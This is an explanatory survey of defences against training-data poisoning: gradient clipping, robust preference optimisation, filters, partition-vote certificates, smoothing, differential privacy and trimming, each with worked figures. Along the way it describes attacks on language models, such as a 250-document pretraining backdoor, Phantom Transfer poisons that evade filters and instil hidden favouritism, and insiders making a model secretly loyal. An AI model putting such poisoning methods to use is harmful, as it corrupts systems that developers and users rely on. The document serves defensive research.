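Suppose a logistic model is 95% sure an email is legitimate. The gradient is the email's feature vector multiplied by the model's error, which is 0.05 if the label is correct and 0.95 if a random flip has changed it. If the feature vector has norm 10, the gradients have norms 0.5 and 9.5. Clipping with C = 4 reduces the second to 4, so the false label moves the model's weights 8 times as far as a correct one instead of 19 times.

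A targeted attacker may depend on a few poisons with very large gradients. If one poison has a gradient of length 20, clipping gradients to length 4 means the attacker needs five such poisons to have the same effect on the update.

Hong and colleagues tested random flips on their two-class clothing task. With flipped examples equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping at C = 4 reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Adding noise gave no further benefit. In targeted attacks, clipping and noise together prevented an attacker with a single poison from getting the chosen image misclassified. Attackers could still succeed by adding more poisons than they would need without the defense.

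Gradient clipping did not work against an optimised attack with a broad goal. At the 40% level, clipping at C = 2 increased the loss of accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%. One likely reason is that clipping limits the length of a gradient but not its direction, so poisons can still dominate when many of them push the same way. Clipping also reduces the influence of clean examples that the model gets wrong, which could otherwise correct it.

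Koh and colleagues saw a similar problem with regularisation, which also limits how much one example can affect the model. Under the L2 filter, stronger regularisation generally increased the damage, because the model became less able to fit the clean data alongside the poisons.

Clipping can reduce accuracy even without an attack if it weakens the influence of rare or difficult examples that the model needs to learn from. Noise can reduce accuracy further, and Hong and colleagues considered only noise levels that reduced the clipped model's accuracy by no more than 10%.

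Their measure of damage does not include this loss of clean accuracy, because it compares each poisoned model with a clean model trained in the same way. If an undefended model were 90% accurate on clean data and a defended one 85%, relative losses of 2.8% and 1.1% would leave them at 87.5% and 84.1%. The defended model would lose less accuracy to the poison but still be less accurate under attack.

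### Training for unreliable preferences

Developers can also limit the effect of false labels in preference data. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO) to allow for differences between the training data and later use. It minimises the loss under the worst change, within set limits, in the mix of user groups, the requests and the preferences.

For the labels, a limit ρ sets how much of the probability can move to the opposite preference. Let m be the model's margin, which measures how strongly it favours the answer that the label marks as better. With DPO's usual logistic loss, the worst case is

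log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ρ · max(m, 0)

The second term penalises confidence. With ρ = 0.1, training on a comparison stops increasing its margin at about 2.2 (90% confidence in the label), whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing it. The penalty therefore limits how thoroughly a large model can memorise a false label.

The formula also implies that the penalty makes a label-flipping attack harder. In the simplified version of ordinary DPO that Yang and colleagues analysed, each flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount. The penalty multiplies that change by 1 − ρ, except when the margin is exactly zero. At ρ = 0.1, an attacker would need about 11% more flips to shift the gradient as far, whether they picked the comparisons at random or by margin.

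This calculation holds the model's parameters fixed, so it does not show how a fully trained model would behave. A test should use both random flips and flips chosen by margin, because the two may affect training differently. Random flips include many close calls, where a false label resembles honest disagreement, while flipping only clear-cut comparisons produces labels that contradict most of the other data.

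Training that protects against changes in the mix of groups could help a targeted attacker. It gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and an attacker who concentrates flips in one small group raises that group's loss. If the group supplies 10% of the data and the method raises its weight to 15%, each flip in it counts 1.5 times as much. Random flips spread evenly across the groups would not have this effect.

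### Raising the price by a constant factor

A filter that catches most poisons may still only make an attack a fixed number of times more expensive. Suppose it catches each poison with probability r, however many there are. An attacker who needs k poisons to survive must then place about

k / (1 − r)

If a filter catches 90% of poisons, the attacker must insert ten times as many. For the 250-document backdoor, the attacker would need about 2,500 documents. If 250 surviving poisons are enough at any dataset size, the attacker would still need only ten times as many for larger datasets.

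Filtering may increase the number of examples an attacker must corrupt by a larger factor for targeted attacks than for random ones. In the example with 10,000 possible corruptions, a filter that caught 80% of both kinds of poison would force the random attacker to corrupt 4,500 examples instead of 900, or five times as many. The targeted attacker would need about 660 instead of 100, or 6.6 times as many, because the additional examples have smaller effects. That is still far fewer than the random attacker would need.

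Neither increase matters much if poisons are cheap. At the 0.15 cents per image that Carlini and colleagues calculated for expired domains, 4,500 images would cost $6.75. The increases matter more to an attacker who has to create a convincing account for each poison or can label only a few examples.

A developer can gain more than a constant factor from a filter by investigating what it catches. Suppose the filter catches only 1% of poisons, but the developer discards everything from the same source after a single catch. An attacker with five poisons has a 95% chance of escaping detection, while one with 250 has an 8% chance. This response works better against large attacks, which random ones usually are, provided the poisons share a source that the developer can identify.

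Filtering does little if inspection can't reveal the poisons. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report such an attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*. They fine-tuned language models on instructions and answers that looked ordinary but made the models favour a chosen person, country or institution.

Draganov and colleagues then gave a filtering model unrealistically good information, including what the attack was and whom or what it promoted. The model checked every example three times, and they removed any example it flagged even once. The attack still worked, and it also worked after another model paraphrased every answer. They cannot say exactly what in the data causes the effect.

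This attack requires poisoning a large share of the data. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. This result differs from that for the pretraining backdoors, probably because this attack changes the model's general attitude, which clean examples can counteract. Adding trustworthy data may therefore be a better defence here than inspecting individual examples.

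### Measuring what a defence costs

Developers also need to know how much a defence reduces accuracy when nobody has poisoned the data. Many studies of backdoor defences report only how much the defence reduces a poisoned model's accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show that this figure can be misleading because it combines the defence's general effect on accuracy with effects of the poisoning.

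They propose training a twin with the same settings and random seed but without the poison, then applying the same defence to it:

tare = accuracy of the twin − accuracy of the twin after the defence

Xu and colleagues tested eight defences on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, using small photographs and a backdoor with a fixed trigger. The defences change the model instead of filtering the data, for example by fine-tuning it on clean images or removing some of its units. Each twin was meant to be clean, but the benchmark does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so each had up to ten poisoned images. The researchers required the attack to succeed less than 5% of the time on these twins.

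Seven defences reduced the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model. Fine-tuning lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 2.10 points but the twin's by only 0.13. The twins had started about 2 points higher than the poisoned models. Xu and colleagues warn that the difference between the two drops reflects this starting accuracy as well as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor.

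Some defences appeared to improve accuracy. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, the training program was set to reduce the step size at a point it never reached. The resulting models were less accurate than they should have been, and fine-tuning recovered some of the lost accuracy. When Xu and colleagues corrected the setting for one of these attacks, the average effect of three defences on accuracy changed from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Of the 48 defence papers they read, two relied on such results to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy.

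The drop also depends on how much clean data the defender has. A defence that prunes the network and then fine-tunes it lowered the twin's score by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

Developers can measure how much filters and gradient clipping degrade a model by training on clean data with and without the defence. For a filter that rejects 40% of examples, the comparison would include the accuracy lost by discarding so much clean data. The result applies whichever attacker the developer expects, because the training data contains essentially no poison. It does not measure how well the defence stops either attacker.

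### What a fair test must report

A fair test should compare random and chosen poisons with the same goal and budget. Researchers should repeat the random attack with many draws, since one draw may be unusually weak or strong. In Muhamed and colleagues' language-model experiments, the best chosen sets succeeded about three times as often as random ones, so a defence tested only on an average random set could look much safer than it is. The test should also include larger random attacks that do as much damage as the chosen one, because a filter that removes 100 poisons may fail against 900.

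Tests should include at least one attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. On Enron, an influence attack whose poisons did not cluster raised the error to no more than 11% when the developer used the loss or SVD filter. A version that clustered its poisons and handled whole-number word counts better raised the error to 18.3% under the best of the five filters. The clean error was 3%, so a developer who tested only the weaker attack would have underestimated the added error by almost half. Researchers should also report what the adaptive attacker had to know and how long the computation took, so readers can judge who could carry out the attack.

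For attacks with narrow goals, tests should include results for the most vulnerable inputs, which researchers can sometimes predict from the training of clean models. If a defence lowers the average attack success rate to 30%, the attack might still succeed 90% of the time on a fifth of the inputs and 15% of the time on the rest. An attacker who can choose the target will pick from that fifth.

Finally, researchers should report the defended model's accuracy on clean data next to that of an undefended model. Even a thorough test covers only the attacks they tried, whereas a certificate covers every attack within a stated budget.

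## Guarantees that hold whichever examples are poisoned

A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for a particular input will stay the same if an attacker corrupts no more than a stated number of training examples. It holds however the attacker picks them, so it covers random poisons, optimised poisons and attacks not yet invented. Its weakness is that the stated number is usually small.

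### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Many certificates for neural networks rely on a vote among separately trained models. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the basic method:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by k and uses the remainder.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
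3. Each model votes on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. A tie goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed list.
4. The developer reads the certificate from the gap between the winner and the runner-up.

An added example lands in only one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. The same is true of a deleted example. If a vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap shrinks by two, so

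certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. The certificate also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger does not fool the models when nobody has poisoned the data.

### A vote of 170 to 60

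Suppose a developer divides 50,000 examples into 250 parts of 200 and trains one model on each. For one test input, 170 models vote for the right class, 60 for the runner-up and 20 for other classes. The right class leads by 110 votes, so the prediction stays correct after any 55 examples are added or deleted if ties go to the right class, and after any 54 otherwise. Either number is about 0.11% of the data.

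An altered example counts as two changes, because altering it can remove it from one part and add it to another, so the same vote certifies only 27 altered examples. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can assign examples to parts by their inputs alone, and the vote again certifies 55 or 54 flips. Levine and Feizi call this version SS-DPA. It also lets every model learn features from all the unlabelled inputs, which the attacker cannot change.

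The certificate assumes that one poison is enough to change a model's vote and that the attacker puts each poison in a different part that votes for the right class. An attacker who knows the rule can easily choose the part, since changing one pixel by one level moves an image to the next part. Random additions sometimes share a part or land in parts that already vote for the wrong class. Even if every poisoned part switched to the runner-up, a random attacker would need about 91 additions to overturn this vote, compared with 55 or 56 for one who placed them perfectly. In practice the difference may be much larger, because a random poison will seldom change a model's vote on its own.

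A random attacker who flips 5% of the labels corrupts 2,500 examples, or about ten in each part of 200. The chance that a given part has no flipped labels is less than 1 in 20,000, so the certificate no longer applies. The prediction may still be right, depending on how much ten wrong labels affect a model trained on 200 examples. About a third of the 170 correct models would have to switch to the runner-up to overturn the vote. If a tenth switched, the right class would still win by 153 to 77. An attacker who could choose which 2,500 labels to flip would concentrate about 45 of them in each of 55 parts.

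### What researchers have certified

A vote of 170 to 60 is better than most images get on CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 training images. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the largest number of changes at which at least half of test images are correctly classified and certified.

| Parts | Accuracy, any change to the data | Median certificate (additions or deletions) | Accuracy, label flips only | Median certificate (flips) |
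|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, so a large certificate requires many parts, which leaves each model fewer examples to learn from. With 250 parts, a single model was right only 35% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the votes were too divided to give large certificates. The label-flip version avoids most of this loss of accuracy because its models share features learned from all the images. The loss is also smaller on easy tasks such as MNIST, where 1,200 parts gave 95.9% accuracy and a median certificate of 448 additions or deletions.

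Later methods can give larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several overlapping parts. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. In the example, if 15 of the 20 models that had voted for other classes now chose the correct one, the tally would become 185 to 65. The certificate could rise from 55 to 60, provided the attacker had no easier way to change the result, such as getting a different class into the second round.

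With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, the best run-off version correctly classified and certified 56% of test images against 15 additions or deletions, compared with 36% for Finite Aggregation. With 250 parts, the highest figure Rezaei and colleagues reported for 50 additions or deletions, which is close to the certificate in the worked example, was about 21%.

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an input right, then a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisons proportional to N/n. If that is true, partitioning the data and using the most data-efficient learner on each part is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

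### Looking inside each part

The basic certificate assumes that one flipped label can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would change enough votes to alter the ensemble's prediction. If every model in the example needed three flips to change its vote, an attacker would need at least 165 flips instead of 55.

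For one strongly regularised type of model on CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 label flips when the data was divided into 10 parts and 173 when it was divided into 1,000. The finer division weakened the guarantee because models trained on more data were harder to mislead. Both medians are below the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi certified with a different kind of model, although the two papers define the median slightly differently. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified some predictions of a single model trained on all the data against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Their calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but the approximation for real networks improves with width.

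To cover 2,500 flips in the 250-part example, such a calculation would have to show that the models could typically withstand about 45 wrong labels out of 200. Random flipping puts only about ten wrong labels in each part, so a model can be safe in practice from 5% random noise even when no certificate can cover an attacker who chooses which 2,500 labels to flip.

### The price of many models

Aggregation can mean training and storing thousands of models and running all of them for every prediction, as *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out. It may also require thousands of times more data than a single classifier. Training is not always slower, since each model is trained on only a small share of the data. Rezaei and colleagues trained 250 models for the simplest run-off version in about 3 hours on one graphics processor, while a version of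 Finite Aggregation with 16 times as many models took about 47 hours.

The loss of data is a more serious obstacle for language models. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their pretraining backdoor. A certificate against that many would require at least 500 models, even if they all gave the same output, and each would learn from at most 0.2% of the text.

Splitting the data is also difficult when the examples depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that classify items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. On one dataset, dividing the labels among 100 parts reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%. The paper's method generally restored it to between 70% and 80%. When the attacker could poison both labels and links, the data were too sparse to divide into more than about ten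 parts, and the certificates were nearly useless against even one change.

### Smoothing against label flips

Developers can also use randomised smoothing, which gives a certificate by adding noise to the training data. To protect against label flips, they flip each label with probability q, train a model, and repeat this many times with new random flips. They then use the models' most common prediction. Since every training run includes many random flips, a few more from an attacker have a limited effect on the results.

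With two classes, each flip by the attacker can multiply the probability of any set of noisy labels by at most (1 − q)/q. After r flips,

chance of a wrong prediction ≤ chance before the attack × ((1 − q)/q)ʳ

The most common prediction stays correct as long as this chance is below one half. If q is 0.4, each flip multiplies the limit by 1.5. A prediction that was wrong in 0.1% of training runs is then safe from 15 flips. A more exact calculation that uses the full distribution of the noise raises this to more than 50 flips.

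More noise reduces the effect of each of the attacker's flips but also leaves the models less to learn from. Levine and Feizi compared their partitioning method with one that Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2020, which calculates the average result directly for linear classifiers instead of training many models. On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues' method certified a median of 175 flips, compared with 392 for partitioning. On MNIST, their method had a clean accuracy below 60% and a median certificate below 200 flips, while partitioning into 3,000 parts had a clean accuracy of 94% and a median certificate of 645 flips.

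*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends smoothing to attackers who alter inputs as well as labels. Each model trains on a random sample of the data, with noise added to the inputs and labels. The guarantee holds within separate limits on how many training examples the attacker alters, how far each training input moves, how the labels change, and how far the test input moves.

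These limits matter for data-level stealth because an attacker who makes each poison hard to notice by altering pixels only faintly also makes it easier for the noise to drown out. A developer may therefore be able to certify a prediction against a larger number of faint poisons than obvious ones.

### Guarantees from differential privacy

Strict differential privacy guarantees that changing one training example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most eᵋ, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For neural networks, developers usually achieve a slightly weaker version by clipping gradients and adding noise, the combination that Hong and colleagues tested.

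*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies the limit once for each poisoned example, so k poisons can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most eᵏᵋ. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an outcome the attacker wants has a 0.1% chance on clean data. Ten poisons can raise that chance to at most 0.27%, and 50 can raise it to at most 15%. At 70 poisons the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If ε is 1, this happens at seven.

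This bound weakens exponentially with each added poison, whereas a partition certificate gives full protection up to its limit and none beyond it. The privacy bound also covers every possible outcome of training, including a general loss of accuracy. A partition certificate covers only one prediction at a time. Keeping the probability of the 0.1% outcome below 50% after 2,500 poisons would require an ε of about 0.0025, which is far stricter than developers normally use. A smaller ε generally requires more noise and reduces accuracy.

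The attacker in this analysis knows the clean data and the learning algorithm but not the random noise. Ma and colleagues' attacks on private models did less damage than the bound allowed. Real protection may therefore be stronger than the guarantee, or better attacks may exist.

The more common form of differential privacy allows a small probability, δ, in addition to the factor eᵋ. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies individual predictions more tightly by using the smallest possible δ for every value of ε instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. The method can also combine noise during training with noise on the test input, which covers backdoors whose triggers change the input only slightly. It also works with partitioning, and the paper reports experiments on both versions using MNIST and CIFAR-10.

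### A bound for preference data

Yang, Xu and Lai had earlier calculated how label flips move a simplified form of DPO. In October 2026, their paper *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* used the same mathematics for a defence called Trim-K. The developer chooses K, the largest number of flipped labels they want to withstand, and scores each comparison by how far flipping its label would move the gradient. The score is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker cannot change it by flipping labels. The developer then removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, without trying to work out which labels are false.

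Let N be the number of comparisons and s the largest score that remains. For any set of up to K flips,

error in the average gradient ≤ error from removing clean comparisons + K·s/(N − K)

The second term covers flips that survive the trimming, and it grows roughly in proportion to K when K is small compared with N. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels, but setting K too high makes the developer discard useful data. The proof also assumes that each answer has fixed features and that training stays within a limited region.

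The first term matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues show that it is at most

(K·s + the sum of the K removed scores) / N

Without a defence, K flips can move the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The general limit for Trim-K is therefore never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO. Trimming improves the guarantee only if the removed comparisons would have affected the model in much the same way as the rest, so that the first term is far below its maximum.

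The main experiments flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons, which Yang and colleagues describe as a severe test. They measured how far each model's preferences moved from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring comparisons, trimming reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Trimming is ideally suited to that attack because it removes the flipped comparisons. Against an attack that steered training towards a chosen model, trimming reduced the distance by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118, when regularisation was the same with and without trimming. Against smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the flips.

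A second version, Soft-Trim-K, gives the highest-scoring comparisons less weight instead of removing them. It reduced the distance to 0.064 in the first attack. It keeps more clean information, but Yang and colleagues do not claim that its worst-case bound is always better.

### Combining defences

All these guarantees weaken or disappear when the attacker can corrupt enough of the data. Developers can make that harder by capping the number of examples from any one source, which forces an attacker to obtain more accounts, websites or annotators. With a cap of ten examples per account, an attacker would need 10 accounts to place the 100 chosen corruptions in the earlier example, or 90 accounts to place the 900 equivalent random ones.

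Provenance checks establish who supplied each example and whether anyone has changed it since. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) proposes that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all the data they train on. It also recommends vetting data generated midway through training, because an attacker with access to the partly trained model could craft harmless-looking poisons for it. The note is mainly about future attackers, including insiders, who might make a powerful model secretly loyal to someone.

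Other measures withhold information the attacker needs to choose poisons. Hiding the training data makes weak points harder to find, as Deng and colleagues showed for feature selection. Limiting trial fine-tuning would restrict searches like the one Muhamed and colleagues ran through a commercial interface. Such limits would not stop an attacker who could run a similar model privately, although poisons chosen that way often worked less well on other models.

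| Measure | Attacker cost or effect | Attack it hinders most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on examples per source | Raises the price of volume | Random | Inferred |
| Provenance checks | Raise the price of volume | Random | Partly tested: image hashes reveal replaced files, but tracking all training data is a proposal |
| Hidden training data | Raises the price of choosing | Targeted | Tested for feature selection, inferred for large models |
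| Limits on trial fine-tuning | Raise the price of choosing | Targeted | Inferred from attacks that relied on trials |
| Secret filter details | Raise the price of choosing | Targeted | Inferred |
| Partitioning | Limits the effect of a small number of poisons | Both | Proven, and tested mainly on small image datasets |
| Noise-tolerant training | Limits the effect of each poison | Random | Tested, with mixed results against optimised poisons |
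| Trimming preference data | Limits the effect of high-impact flips | Targeted | Tested, mostly with large attacks |

Combining a partition certificate with some filters can undermine the guarantee, which requires that one poison affect only one model. If a filter compares every example with an average over the whole dataset, one poison can shift that average and change which clean examples the filter removes from other parts. The developer can avoid this by filtering each part separately or by applying a fixed rule to each example on its own. Levine and Feizi had to correct a similar problem in existing code that adjusted every image using statistics from the entire training set. They calculated the statistics separately for each part instead.

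Partitioning and source controls can also reinforce each other. If a developer puts all the data from one source in the same part, a corrupt source can affect only one model, however many examples it supplies. The vote of 170 to 60 would then survive 55 corrupt sources, or 54 if ties went to the runner-up. This guarantee follows from the same proof, but it holds only if the attacker cannot disguise one source as another. It is of little use if new accounts or domains are easy to obtain, or if a few large sources supply most of the data.

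Forethought recommends testing defences in rounds. One team freezes its filters and audits, while another tries to plant harmful behaviour without being caught. The attackers gradually become able to insert large amounts of poison (a larger poison budget), practise getting past the frozen defences (a profitability oracle), and inspect the model partway through training (a gradient oracle). If an attack succeeds, the defenders improve their methods and the attackers try again.
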